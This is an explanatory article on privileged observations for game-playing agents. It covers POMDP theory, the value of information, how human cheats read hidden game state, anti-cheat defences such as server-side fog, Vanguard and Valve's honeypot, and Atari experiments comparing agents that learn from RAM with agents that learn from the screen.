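# Privileged observations as cheating: game state, memory access and the screen-only standard for game-playing agents

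## States, observations and what counts as privileged

Game-playing agents are computer programs that play games, sometimes to win but more often, in research, to test how well a program can see, plan and learn. Like a human player, an agent can act only on the information it receives. A privileged observation is information a player receives that a normal player would not get under the rules of the game or the stated conditions of a test. Human cheaters get it from tools such as wallhacks, which show opponents through walls. Researchers have often openly given agents similar information by reading a console's memory or connecting the agent to the game through a programming interface (API).

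Whether an observation is privileged depends on the standard used for the test. In a screen-only test, the agent receives only the rendered image from the game, so giving it a readout of the player's coordinates breaks the rules. The same readout is an ordinary observation in a test where every agent receives it. Two agents tested under different standards may therefore have solved rather different problems, even if their scores on the same game are equal.

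### The formal model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took the vocabulary of states and observations from operations research. The state, written s, is everything the game program needs to compute what happens next, such as the position and health of every unit, the cards in every hand and the time left on the clock. The observation, written o, is what the player receives at a given moment. A policy is the player's rule for choosing actions.

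If the player always sees the state, the model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy can then simply assign an action to each state.

Most games do not show the player the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o|s), the probability that the player receives o when the state is s. In the general form, the observation can also depend on the action just taken, which matters when the player moves a camera, for example. The player never receives s itself, and two places can look the same but require different moves, so a policy has to choose actions based on the history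 of observations and actions, not just the latest observation.

An ideal player can summarize that history as a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state and is updated by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. An agent starts on one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west. If it does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four change from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has learned a good deal about its position from seeing only identical squares, though a readout of the square's number would have given its exact position immediately.

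In this notation, a privileged observation changes O but not the states, transitions or rewards, so the player gets more information about the same game.

### Three kinds of privilege

One way an agent's view can be better than a player's is by including hidden information, meaning facts that the rules keep from the player. Many strategy games have a fog of war, which hides the parts of the map that none of the player's units can see. An agent that receives the position of an enemy army in the fog can tell apart two states that would look the same on an honest player's screen. The honest player could send a scout to find the army, but a scout takes resources to build and the opponent can kill it.

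A structured observation gives the agent facts as numbers or text instead of an image it must interpret. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II that received the attributes of visible units, a spatial map and some overall statistics, but nothing hidden by the fog of war. Because this information came as data, the agent never had to find a unit in a picture or read a health bar. *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark built on the team game League of Legends, instead gives the agent a screenshot, an instruction and its own recent history, with no list of units and their coordinates or health. The benchmark's evaluator uses game-state data, but the agent does not see it.

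An agent can also gain an advantage by skipping the actions or time a human needs to see facts that the game shows only on request. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes this for OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2. Human players have to click on parts of the map to see what is there, while the network received the same information at every time step. The paper treats clicking to view as an artefact of real-time games and puts more weight on the fact that the system had no information unavailable to humans. That is reasonable for planning wargames, but it is a weaker defence of a match between people and a machine in the same real-time game, where looking at one part of the map takes time away from everything else. The StarCraft camera raises the same problem.

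The POMDP framework needs no additions to represent what a player gives up by inspecting something, because it treats actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. If an interface supplies the information whatever the player does, the player no longer has to give up anything to get it.

A single channel can provide all of these privileges. A program that reads the game's working memory may get enemy positions in the fog (hidden information), the health of a visible unit as an exact number (structured observation) and the contents of an unopened menu (no inspection needed). The agent's advantage therefore depends on which values it read, and the description "the agent read memory" does not specify them.

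### When more information cannot hurt

Intuitively, a better view can only help, and this is a theorem for a single player whose environment does not react to what the player knows. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source of information is more informative than another if, in any decision problem, a decision-maker can attain with it every result attainable with the other. He proved that this holds whenever the poorer signal can be produced by adding noise to the richer one.

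The proof relies on imitation. Suppose one player has an exact map of the enemy's positions and another has a map on which every dot has moved a few steps in a random direction. The player with the exact map can shift the dots at random and then follow whatever plan the other player would have followed, so their best result is never worse. The player with the noisy map can't imitate the other in this way because, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, a noisy copy cannot restore what it discards. Blackwell's theorem also includes the converse. If one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, then some process of adding noise must turn the first into the second. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the general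 equivalence and dropped an earlier restriction to finitely many outcomes.

The result also holds for play over multiple steps. Krishnamurthy (2018), in *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP*, states that noisier observations never raise the best achievable reward in POMDPs where the actions select a sensor. The imitation argument still works when actions also move pieces, because the player can add fresh noise at every step.

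Let J(O) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve with observation function O. If a privilege changes O into O′, the value of the extra information is J(O′) − J(O). *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019), which concerns the inspection and maintenance of structures, shows that at each step, under the optimal policy, perfect information is worth at least as much as imperfect information and neither has negative value.

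The condition about a lone player matters because, with more than one player, extra information can leave everyone worse off. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) recounts a card game in which this happens. A card is red or black with equal probability. One player guesses the colour aloud, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to name the opposite colour, and each can expect to earn $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2. Neither can gain by ignoring the card while the other uses it, because a player who is wrong when the other is right gets nothing.

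Many matches are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that in such games more information cannot hurt the player who receives it if both sides play their equilibrium strategies.

Blackwell's ordering is also partial, and this limit causes more trouble in practice. Many pairs of signals have no ranking because neither is a noisy copy of the other. For example, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values per time step instead of the screen's pixels, as an approximation of what a human player can know. The approximation left out some small pieces of information that humans can get, but the network automatically received information that humans had to click to see. Each side had something the other lacked, so the theorem cannot be used to rank the two views overall.

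### The price of a peek

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate their methods with the tiger problem, a toy game small enough to solve by hand. An agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen, for a penalty of 1 each time, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Researchers still use the problem. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), for example, tests planning by language models with the same rewards, penalties and listening accuracy.

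In the original version, the tiger moves to a random door each time a door opens, and the game continues. The calculations are simpler if the game ends once a door opens, as in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020), and if rewards are not discounted over time.

An agent that opens a door blind can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45.

If it listens once and opens the door where it did not hear the tiger, it can expect

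0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) − 1 = −7.5.

That is far better but still a loss, because a 15% chance of the tiger is too high at these stakes. The agent should listen again. Each report multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the reported side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. A contrary report divides them by the same number, so the two cancel. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of times the agent has heard the tiger on one side minus the number of times it has heard it on the other.

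An agent that waits for a lead of two has odds of 5.67² ≈ 32.1 to 1 of being right, so its chance of error is 1/33.1, or 0.0302. An error turns +10 into −100, a difference of 110, so opening the door has an expected value of 10 − 110 × 0.0302 = 6.678.

Each listen subtracts 1 from the return, so the expected return depends on the average number of listens. Each report moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average. When the agent stops, the lead is two towards the true side with probability 0.9698 and two towards the wrong side with probability 0.0302, so it averages 2 × (0.9698 − 0.0302) = 1.879. At 0.70 per report, reaching that lead takes 1.879/0.70 = 2.685 listens on average. The expected return is therefore 6.678 − 2.685 = 3.993, or about 4.0. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

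| Lead before opening | Chance of opening the tiger's door | Expected payoff from the door | Average number of listens | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (opens blind) | 50% | −45.000 | 0 | −45.000 |
| One | 15% | −6.500 | 1 | −7.500 |
| Two | 3.02% | 6.678 | 2.685 | 3.993 |
| Three | 0.55% | 9.399 | 4.239 | 5.160 |
| Four | 0.10% | 9.893 | 5.703 | 4.190 |

A lead of three is best, at about 5.16. Beyond that point listening cannot pay: the door is already worth 9.40, another listen costs 1, and no door pays more than 10. (Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is enough in their repeated version. There, every extra listen also delays all the later rounds. Counting the step that opens the door, a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step and a lead of three about 0.98.)

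A player who can see through the door never listens, never opens the tiger's door and always gets 10. Seeing through the door is therefore worth 10 − 5.16 = 4.84.

If an agent that used to open doors without listening gets the same peek, its score rises by 55 points. Only 4.84 of those points are the value of the information as defined above, because the agent could have earned the other 50.16 by listening. A before-and-after comparison of a real agent's scores mixes the two in the same way, and nobody knows the best return possible without privileged information in a game the size of StarCraft.

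The value of a peek also depends on how accurate the agent's permitted observations are. Kaelbling and colleagues tried a version in which listening is right only 65% of the time. For the single episode, the method above then gives a best lead of four and an expected return of about −9.80, so the same peek is now worth about 19.80.

All of these figures measure the value of information that the rules hide behind a door. With a small change to the rules, they would measure the value of avoiding an inspection fee instead. Suppose any player may look behind the door for a fee of 2. The best honest plan is then to pay the fee and collect 10, for a return of 8, and a player who looks for free gains exactly 2 more. If the fee rises above 4.84, honest players go back to listening, and a free look is again worth 4.84.

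### Structured observation and imperfect readers

No such change to the tiger problem would make structured observation valuable. If a list of units contains only what the screen already shows, an ideal reasoner could have written the list from the screen. Its beliefs do not change, nor does its best return, and the value of the list is zero. (The list does have to stick to what is visible. An exact health of 437, where the screen shows a bar about half full, smuggles in a little hidden information.)

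Some agents read images badly. A program that turns pixels into a table of units may do work that such an agent could not do itself, and in that case the table is very useful to it. Classical information theory does not capture this benefit, because under it processing a signal can never add information about its source. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that accounts for the observer's computing power, and by that measure computation can create usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) pursues a related idea, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

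*Gym-V* (2026) compared agents that learned from images alone with agents that also got text captions. Captions improved learning on both single-turn puzzles tested and in both games, Minesweeper and FrozenLake. On a puzzle about finding the longest path, the agent with images alone made little progress, while the one with captions soon came close to the best possible return.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) measured the effect on models that judge recorded runs instead of playing. It used a form of oracle perception, a diagnostic setting in which a model gets true facts about the state instead of reading the screen itself. The facts left out the exact objective, the reward and the correct verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got the task, the objective and the verdict all right in 32% of cases with rendered frames and 82% with the stated facts. With both, it fell back to 76.5%, whereas Google's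 Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with both (92.9%) than with facts alone (89.5%). Blackwell's guarantee covers the best possible use of a signal, and GPT-5.4 evidently fell short of that, since an ideal judge could have ignored the frames and kept the 82%.

*LiveCraft* (2026), a benchmark set in a Minecraft-like world, showed a similar effect in actual play. It kept the controls and the clock fixed and changed only what the agent observed. Adding a text readout to the screenshots raised every system's average score, by between 2.3 and 17.4 points. Three systems scored higher still with text alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest system, gained the most from the addition. It scored 38.4 with screenshots alone, 38.6 with text alone and 55.8 with both. Poor vision alone does not explain this gain, because each source apparently gave the model something it could not get from the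 other.

Some of the 17.4-point gain may come from sparing the agent the actions needed to look up information, rather than from structured observation itself, and the experiment has no condition that would separate the two. The readout listed position, orientation, health, hunger, inventory and the block the player was aiming at. In Minecraft itself, health and hunger are always on the screen, but the player has to press a key to see the full inventory and call up a debug overlay to see exact coordinates.

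## Wallhacks, map hacks and memory readers in human play

Anyone who ran software to get a readout like LiveCraft's during an online Dota 2 match would risk a permanent ban. Such cheats work because a player's computer often holds much more information about the match than the screen shows. The amount of extra information depends on how the game divides its work between machines.

### Why hidden data reaches the player's machine

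In most real-time strategy games, the players' computers exchange data directly, without a central server running the match. Each computer therefore holds the positions of everyone's units and buildings, as Bursztein, Hamburg and colleagues explained in *OpenConflict* (2011). The fog of war is only a filter that the game applies when it draws the screen. In POMDP terms, the player's machine holds the full state s and computes the observation o from it. A map hack, which reveals the parts of the map under the fog, only has to bypass the filter.

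This design keeps delays short and the code simple. The computers could instead request each piece of data when a player needs it, but the requests would also reveal information. If one computer requests the contents of a particular corner of the map, an opponent who reads the request can infer that enemy units can see that corner.

In most online shooters, a server runs the match and sends each player's copy of the game, the client, what it needs to draw. Bursztein and colleagues considered security straightforward in slower games with a central server, such as World of Warcraft, because the server can send each client only what that player may know. This is harder in a fast shooter, where an enemy can step around a corner in less time than a message takes to arrive. If the server waits until the enemy is in view, it sends the position too late. Continuously sending all positions avoids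 the delay, but then every client has every player's position.

### How cheats get the data

The most direct method is to read the running game's memory. Bursztein and colleagues built a tool called Kartograph that did this, and used it to remove the fog of war in many popular strategy games. In StarCraft II, it narrowed the search for the map data from about 850 megabytes of memory to 1.3 megabytes. In a demonstration at a 2010 security conference, the team made a working map hack for Age of Empires III in under five minutes. In Warcraft III, the map in memory included the opponent's buildings, and the game removed them before displaying the map.

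Other cheats change what the game draws. Wallhacks draw hidden enemies on the cheater's screen, as Park, Ahmad and Lee explain in *BlackMirror*. A map hack can alter the fog data so that the game displays the whole map. Bursztein and colleagues mention one for a Warhammer game that switched the game into its replay mode, which has no fog.

A cheat can also inspect network traffic, since an enemy's position has to arrive as a message before the game can store it. Finally, Notebookcheck explains that direct memory access (DMA) cards plug into a slot on the motherboard and read the game's memory from outside the game.

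None of these methods has to change anything in the match. If a player of a strategy game adds units by altering memory, the players' copies of the match no longer agree, and the opponent's computer can detect the mismatch. A player who only reads memory sends nothing unusual over the network, and Bursztein and colleagues concluded that a remote observer cannot detect a map hack of this kind.

### Withholding positions: Valorant

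A cheat cannot read data that never reaches the player's machine. Riot Games' *VALORANT Anti-Cheat* puts cheat-resistant game design first and anti-cheat software second in its plan for defending the team shooter Valorant. Paul Chamberlain, the game's anti-cheat lead, has described how Riot built the main part of that design, a server-side fog of war.

In the first prototype, the server drew a straight line from each player's camera to the centre of every other character. If a wall blocked the line, the server stopped sending that character's position. This failed whenever a corner hid an enemy's centre but left a shoulder in view. The enemy stayed invisible, then appeared too late for the player to react. Chamberlain next tried ten lines per character, aimed at the corners of a box around the body as well as its centre and camera. The server still missed some visible slivers, and the checks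 took ten times as much computation.

To allow for latency, the server then stretched the box in the direction of movement by the character's speed multiplied by a look-ahead time somewhat longer than the expected network delay. With a look-ahead of 100 milliseconds, for example, the box around an enemy running at 5 metres per second would extend half a metre further. The client, and therefore a wallhack, would get the enemy's position about a tenth of a second before the enemy came into view.

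Chamberlain then replaced the lines with a table. Riot divides each map into small cells in advance and works out which cells are visible from which others. During a match, the server looks up the player's cell and the enemy's cell, and sends the enemy's position if any part of one cell is visible from any part of the other. Erring towards sending too much prevents enemies from appearing late but exposes some who are still out of sight.

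The table also made the system fast enough to use. In a ten-player match, the server made more than 350 visibility decisions per frame, and the early version of the system took up half of the server's frame time. The table and some other optimizations cut that to under 2%.

Withholding data also caused bugs. If an enemy began defusing the bomb while hidden, the message that started the animation never reached the player, who then came around the corner and saw the enemy standing normally. Riot's engineers had to build a general mechanism to bring clients up to date after missed messages. Chamberlain claims that the finished system drastically reduces how long enemy positions are available, but he gives no figure for the time that remains.

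### Splitting the state between players

A strategy game without a central server can't rely on one to keep hidden information off players' machines. Scrambling the values in memory helps little, because the game has to unscramble them to use them, and Kartograph could find units' data despite such measures. Bursztein and colleagues proposed a cryptographic solution in which each machine stores only what its owner may see.

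Suppose Alice and Bob are playing a game in which Alice's units can see a set of map cells V and Bob's units stand on a set U. Alice's machine needs the contents of the cells that are in both sets, V ∩ U. It should get no information about Bob's other units, and Bob's machine should get none about where Alice is looking. The protocol converts each cell v into an element H(v) of a mathematical group where raising an element to a power is easy but finding the power from the result is impractical.

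1. Bob's machine picks a secret number k. For each occupied cell u, it computes H(u)ᵏ, derives an encryption key from the result and encrypts the data about that cell's units. It sends all the encrypted packages to Alice in random order.
2. For each cell v that Alice can see, her machine picks a random number r and sends H(v)ʳ. Bob's machine cannot tell which cell this came from.
3. Bob's machine raises it to the power k and returns H(v)ʳᵏ.
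4. Alice's machine, which knows r, reverses its own step and obtains H(v)ᵏ. If Bob has units in v, this yields the key to the right package. The packages for cells outside her view stay locked.

The machines then swap roles so that Bob can see Alice's units. Dummy packages and dummy requests hide how many units each side has and how much of the map it can see.

With standard components, each player's computer would have needed about 750 milliseconds for the calculations every time the players synchronized, which is too long for a real-time game. The team reduced the number of requests by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks. It also used weaker encryption, since the secrets only matter until the match ends, and estimated that breaking one key would still take 3,200 machine-years. From 1,000 StarCraft II replays by strong players, it estimated that the calculations would take 22 milliseconds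 on one processor core at the peak of a typical game.

The protocol assumes that Alice's machine requests only cells that her units can see. A modified client could request others, and Bob's machine could not detect this. The paper suggests catching such requests by recording sealed commitments during play and having a server check them after the match, but the team did not build this part.

### Guarding the player's machine

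When hidden data does reach the client, the publisher can try to stop other programs from reading it. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Vanguard反作弊系統深入核心 PC遊戲架構迎來鎖定時代* (何, 2026), older anti-cheat programs ran with the same limited privileges as ordinary applications, and cheats could access a game's memory through standard Windows functions. Riot's Vanguard instead runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, and blocks unauthorized requests for the game's data before Windows can answer them.

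Anti-cheat software reduces players' privacy and limits which computers can run a game. Riot introduced Vanguard with Valorant in 2020 and made it compulsory for League of Legends in May 2024, which ended that game's support for Linux. Vanguard normally starts when the computer does. In June 2026 Riot added an option to start it only with the game, but 3DM's *拳头反作弊Vanguard追加新功能 可设置只在游戏时启动* (2026) lists six conditions for using it, including a recent version of Windows 11 and several hardware security features. Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026) contrasts Vanguard's policies with those of Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye.

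DMA cards bypass the kernel because they read memory without going through Windows. The defence against them is a hardware component called the IOMMU, which limits what memory each attached device may access. Riot revealed a flaw in this protection in a post that Sheep Esports dates to December 18, 2025. TechSpot explains that the firmware on some motherboards reported the protection as active without setting it up properly. The security coordination centre CERT/CC warned that a malicious device could read or change memory on such a machine before the operating system's defences loaded.

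Riot Games began refusing to launch Valorant on some computers until their owners updated the firmware or turned on security features. Riot told players that the warning did not necessarily mean it suspected them of cheating, only that their setup was too similar to those cheaters use. Because this is a much weaker basis for action than a detected cheat, Riot requires an update instead of banning the player.

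In May 2026, several accounts connected with cheating claimed that Vanguard had started blocking most DMA firmware that disguises itself as storage hardware or otherwise relies on storage connections. Sheep Esports (2026) reported further claims that the devices stayed unusable outside the game unless the owner turned off the IOMMU or reinstalled Windows. Notebookcheck repeated the claim but gave reinstalling Windows as the only remedy. Riot posted a picture of a pile of the devices and called them "a $6k paperweight". Hardware readers have evidently become harder to use, but complaints from cheaters and a publisher's boasts are poor evidence of how many still work.

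### Detecting cheats from play

A publisher can also look for signs of cheating in recorded matches, without inspecting the player's computer. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) does this for Valve's shooter Counter-Strike 2. For each kill, the system measures the crosshair's speed, acceleration and changes of direction over about a second and a half. It combines these measurements across a match to classify the player as a cheater or not. The data covered 5,486 players, and human reviewers had checked the labels.

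The paper reports an average recall of 88.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.9%. Recall usually means the share of cheaters a system catches, but Zhang and colleagues average it over cheaters and honest players in proportion to their numbers. This average always equals overall accuracy, and the paper's recall and accuracy columns are identical. It makes the system look better because honest players greatly outnumber cheaters. In the default test set, with 127 cheaters and 1,754 honest players, a system that flagged nobody would be right 93% of the time.

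The shares of cheaters caught and honest players flagged can be calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and group sizes. In the default test, the system must have caught about 96 of the 127 cheaters (76%) and flagged about 178 of the 1,754 honest players (10%), so only about a third of the flagged players were cheating. These counts also match the one remaining score in the paper's results. For the other ways of dividing the data into training and test sets, the same calculation gives a share of cheaters caught from about 30% to over 90%.

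Zhang and colleagues put the gaming platform's own system at 47.5% recall and a 10.1% false-positive rate. They do not say whether they averaged those figures in the same way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. They insist that a person review each case before a ban.

These figures also do not measure how well wallhacks are detected, because the labels do not separate them from cheats that aim for the player. XGuardian did catch one cheater who used only a wallhack. That player showed unusually little movement before a fight, because the crosshair was already where the enemy would appear. A cheater who switches the wallhack off before each fight, or passes enemy positions to a teammate, may leave no trace in the aim.

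*AntiCheatPT* (Loo, Luzkov and Burelli, 2025) uses a model to classify single kills in Counter-Strike 2 as cheating or honest, based on four seconds of data about the attacker and the victim. The model was 89.2% accurate on kills from matches outside its training data. It caught 63% of the kills by cheaters, and 85% of the kills it flagged were by cheaters. It wrongly flagged 3.2% of honest kills. If these errors were independent, an honest player with 20 kills would have a 48% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Loo and colleagues recommend judging several kills together.

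They also checked Valve's bans against human judgment, in a sample of 50 from matches with at least one banned player. The reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the bans, but the bans covered only 24.7% of the cheaters the reviewers found. The reviewers counted players as honest unless the evidence of cheating was beyond reasonable doubt, so a careful wallhack user could have passed as honest in both the sample and the model's training data.

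Better statistics may not solve this problem, because cheating and learning an opponent's habits can produce much the same play. Chamberlain points out that an opponent waiting in the right place may have a wallhack, or may have noticed that your team attacks the same spot every round.

### Valve's planted data

In February 2023, Valve announced that it had banned more than 40,000 Dota 2 accounts on a different kind of evidence. The cheats involved could read information that the Dota client used internally but did not show in normal play. mxdwn Games, which dates Valve's post to February 21, suggested that the advantages might have included zooming the camera further out and knowing when the enemy could see you. (The second is hidden information, while the first mainly saves the player from moving the camera.)

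Kerr (2023), in *Valve uses "honeypot" to catch and permanently ban 40,000 cheaters in Dota*, quotes most of Valve's post. Once Valve understood how the cheats worked, it released a patch that added a honeypot, a section of data inside the client that "would never be read during normal gameplay" but that the cheats would read along with everything else. Valve permanently banned the accounts that read this data, and said the method gave it "extremely high confidence that every ban was well-deserved". It also fixed the underlying flaw.

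PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them* reports that Valve thanked players who had reported suspicious behaviour or reviewed recorded cases. Valve based the bans themselves on the reads, however.

Honeypot evidence is stronger because honest players almost never produce it. In XGuardian's default test, a flag was about 7.5 times as likely for a cheater as for an honest player (76% against 10%), which moved the odds of cheating from 1 to 14 to about 1 to 2. Suppose instead that a honeypot caught half of all cheaters and that a fault caused one honest account in 100,000 to trigger it. A cheater would then be 50,000 times as likely as an honest player to trigger it, and the same starting odds would become about 3,600 to 1. Valve has published no error rate, so these numbers are only illustrative, but any trap that the normal game never touches will have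 a large ratio. Detection depends on whether the player's account read the planted data, regardless of how well the person plays.

Valve treats reading the game's data as the offence, whether or not the player benefited from the information or even looked at it. In its post, Valve warned that anyone running "any application that reads data from the Dota client" while playing could receive a permanent ban, and that professional players would also lose access to all Valve's competitive events. Vanguard enforces much the same rule by blocking unauthorized access to a game's data. The rule is strict but also practical, because a publisher can sometimes observe a read but can hardly ever observe what a player did with the information.

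### When reading the screen is also cheating

Screen-only benchmarks make a similar distinction for agents. But in a match between people, a program that looks only at the screen can still be a cheat. The cheats that Zhang and colleagues want to detect include aimbots that find enemies in screen captures. 何 reports that cheaters have been turning to image recognition, and to external hardware that imitates human input, as kernel-level protection spreads. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) is about defences against this kind of "visual" cheating.

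A visual aimbot works from the same picture as the player, so it has no hidden information, but it takes over the work of spotting and aiming at targets. Blizzard also penalized automation in its card game Hearthstone, permanently banning several thousand accounts for using programs that automate play. Blizzard's *Continued Actions Against Botting in Hearthstone* identifies the automation itself as the violation and does not mention what the programs could see.

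Valve has also acted against an add-on that used only public data. The Dota 2 add-on looked up other players' match histories while the teams were choosing their heroes, so its users could ban an opponent's favourites. Dot Esports reported that Valve cut off access to player profiles during that phase and restored it once the match loaded.

These rules protect contests between unaided people, whereas a screen-only benchmark tests a program. Blizzard could therefore ban the account of an agent that plays Hearthstone from screenshots, even if the agent fully meets a screen-only standard.

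## Atari: console memory or the screen

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), one of the most widely used research benchmarks, officially lets agents read a game's memory, a practice that can get a Dota 2 player banned. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software, which lets a program play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. ALE runs the games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. It can give an agent the screen, the 128 bytes of the console's working memory (RAM), or both. By default, the agent receives the screen.

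This choice let researchers measure how much memory access helps a learning program. In experiments from 2012 and 2016, the advantage was small and inconsistent, and agents with memory access often did worse.

### What the screen and the memory contain

The Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 pixels high, with 128 possible colours, and the console draws 60 frames a second. A single frame takes up about 230 times as many bits as the RAM. The RAM is nevertheless the better guide to what happens next, because the game has to keep its whole internal state there, including the positions of objects, timers and health. (Some cartridges had extra memory of their own, which Bellemare and colleagues left out.)

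A single frame does not show the full state of a game. A still image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Some objects can also be missing, because the console's limited hardware led programmers to draw them only every few frames. On a 1970s television, the glow of the previous frame faded slowly enough to hide the gaps. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) gives the example of Space Invaders, where enemy shots appear only in every second frame, so an agent that saw only the other frames would never see a shot.

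Screen-based agents usually get around both problems by combining frames. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes the current default settings. Each action lasts four frames, and the software merges the last two into one image by keeping the larger value of each pixel. The agent then receives the four most recent merged images. Castro found that changing these settings can greatly change an agent's score, and argues that researchers should treat ALE as a POMDP whose frames are observations.

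RAM comes much closer to being the state than the screen does. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) call it "the real state of the emulator". They add in a footnote that the state also includes registers (small storage cells in the processor) and timers, but that the RAM and the joystick inputs are enough to infer the next state.

Even so, an ideal player would gain little from the RAM. The console had no source of randomness, and the original ALE started each game in the same state, so a player who knew the game's program and remembered all its own moves could calculate the current state without seeing the screen. In the notation used earlier, J(O′) − J(O) would be zero for any extra observation. A less knowledgeable agent can also exploit this determinism by memorizing a sequence of moves that scores well.

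Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions" to prevent this. The environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, so the agent has to look at the game to find out what happened. Another common precaution is to begin each game with a random number of idle moves, from 0 to 30. A good player could probably soon tell the resulting starting points apart, since there are at most 31. A perfect player could therefore work out almost everything in the RAM from the screen and its own moves, so comparisons of RAM and screen mostly test which form a learning program can use more easily.

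### Hand-built features

Bellemare and colleagues compared five agents that used the same learning method with different inputs. The method, SARSA(λ), predicts future reward as a weighted sum of features and adjusts the weights as the agent plays. The choice of features matters a great deal because the agent can learn only what a weighted sum of them can express.

Four of the agents used features from the screen. The Basic agent divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each. BASS used only eight colours but added every pair of features, such as green in one tile and red in another. DISCO tried to detect objects and their velocities, and LSH used random projections to give similar screens similar features. The fifth agent used the console's memory instead of the screen. Its features were the 1,024 bits of RAM and the logical AND of each of the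 523,776 pairs of bits.

The team tuned the agents on five games and tested them on 50 others. In each trial, an agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning, to measure its score. An episode was one game, cut off after five minutes of play. The reported scores are averages over 30 trials.

The RAM agent, "surprisingly, did not outperform image-based methods". Across 55 games, it did significantly better than BASS in 20 and significantly worse in 29. It did about as well as Basic (better in 25, worse in 22) and clearly better than LSH (36 to 15) and DISCO (41 to 9). Results varied widely by game. The RAM agent averaged 44 points in Boxing, where the best screen agent averaged 15.5, but only 304 in Zaxxon, where the best screen agent averaged 3,365.

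The RAM agent lost to BASS, which used the screen, in 29 games, although a perfect learner could have used the RAM to work out what the console was about to draw. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that the image carries structure that is hard to extract from the bits. The team also helped three of the screen agents by removing the static background in advance, using at least 18,000 sample screens per game. The RAM agent had no comparable preparation, so the experiment compared raw memory with partly processed screens.

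### Learned features

Deep Q-learning made much of this feature-building unnecessary because it trains a neural network that learns its own features. The network predicts the future reward from each possible action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) demonstrated the method on Atari games "using only raw pixels as input".

Sygnowski and Michalewski used this network as their benchmark and ran the same algorithm on the console's RAM instead of the screen. They chose Breakout, Seaquest and Bowling. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that shoots enemies and rescues divers, and must bring a diver to the surface before the air runs out. Bowling was hard for deep Q-networks.

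One of the two RAM networks had two hidden layers and the other had four, with 128 units in each layer. Two mixed networks took both the screen and the RAM. The simpler one added the RAM just before the final layer, while the deeper one processed the RAM in its own layers before combining it with the screen. The table gives the best score each network reached in the basic experiments and the earlier RAM agent's scores.

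| Agent | Input | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, Bellemare and colleagues | RAM | 4.0 | 594 | 29.3 |
| Benchmark deep Q-network | Screen | 213.1 | 1,808 | 54.0 |
| Two hidden layers | RAM | 99.6 | 1,360 | 58.3 |
| Four hidden layers | RAM | 178.0 | 2,680 | 66.3 |
| Simple mixed network | Screen and RAM | 143.7 | 489 | Not reported |
| Deeper mixed network | Screen and RAM | 67.6 | 1,700 | Not reported |

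The larger RAM network lost to the screen network in Breakout but beat it in Seaquest. It also scored slightly higher in Bowling, where all the agents played at a rudimentary level. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, its best Seaquest score rose to 2,805.

These differences are less reliable than they look. Scores swung widely during training, especially for the RAM networks, and Sygnowski and Michalewski reported the best result from each run, which favours networks whose scores fluctuate more. When they retested their best Breakout networks for longer, every score was about 30% lower, including the benchmark's.

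The difference is much larger between the two agents that read the same 128 bytes but used different learning methods. In Breakout, the weighted sum scored 4 and the larger network scored 178. The two teams evaluated their agents differently, but that can hardly explain so large a gap, so changing the learning method evidently mattered far more than changing the input.

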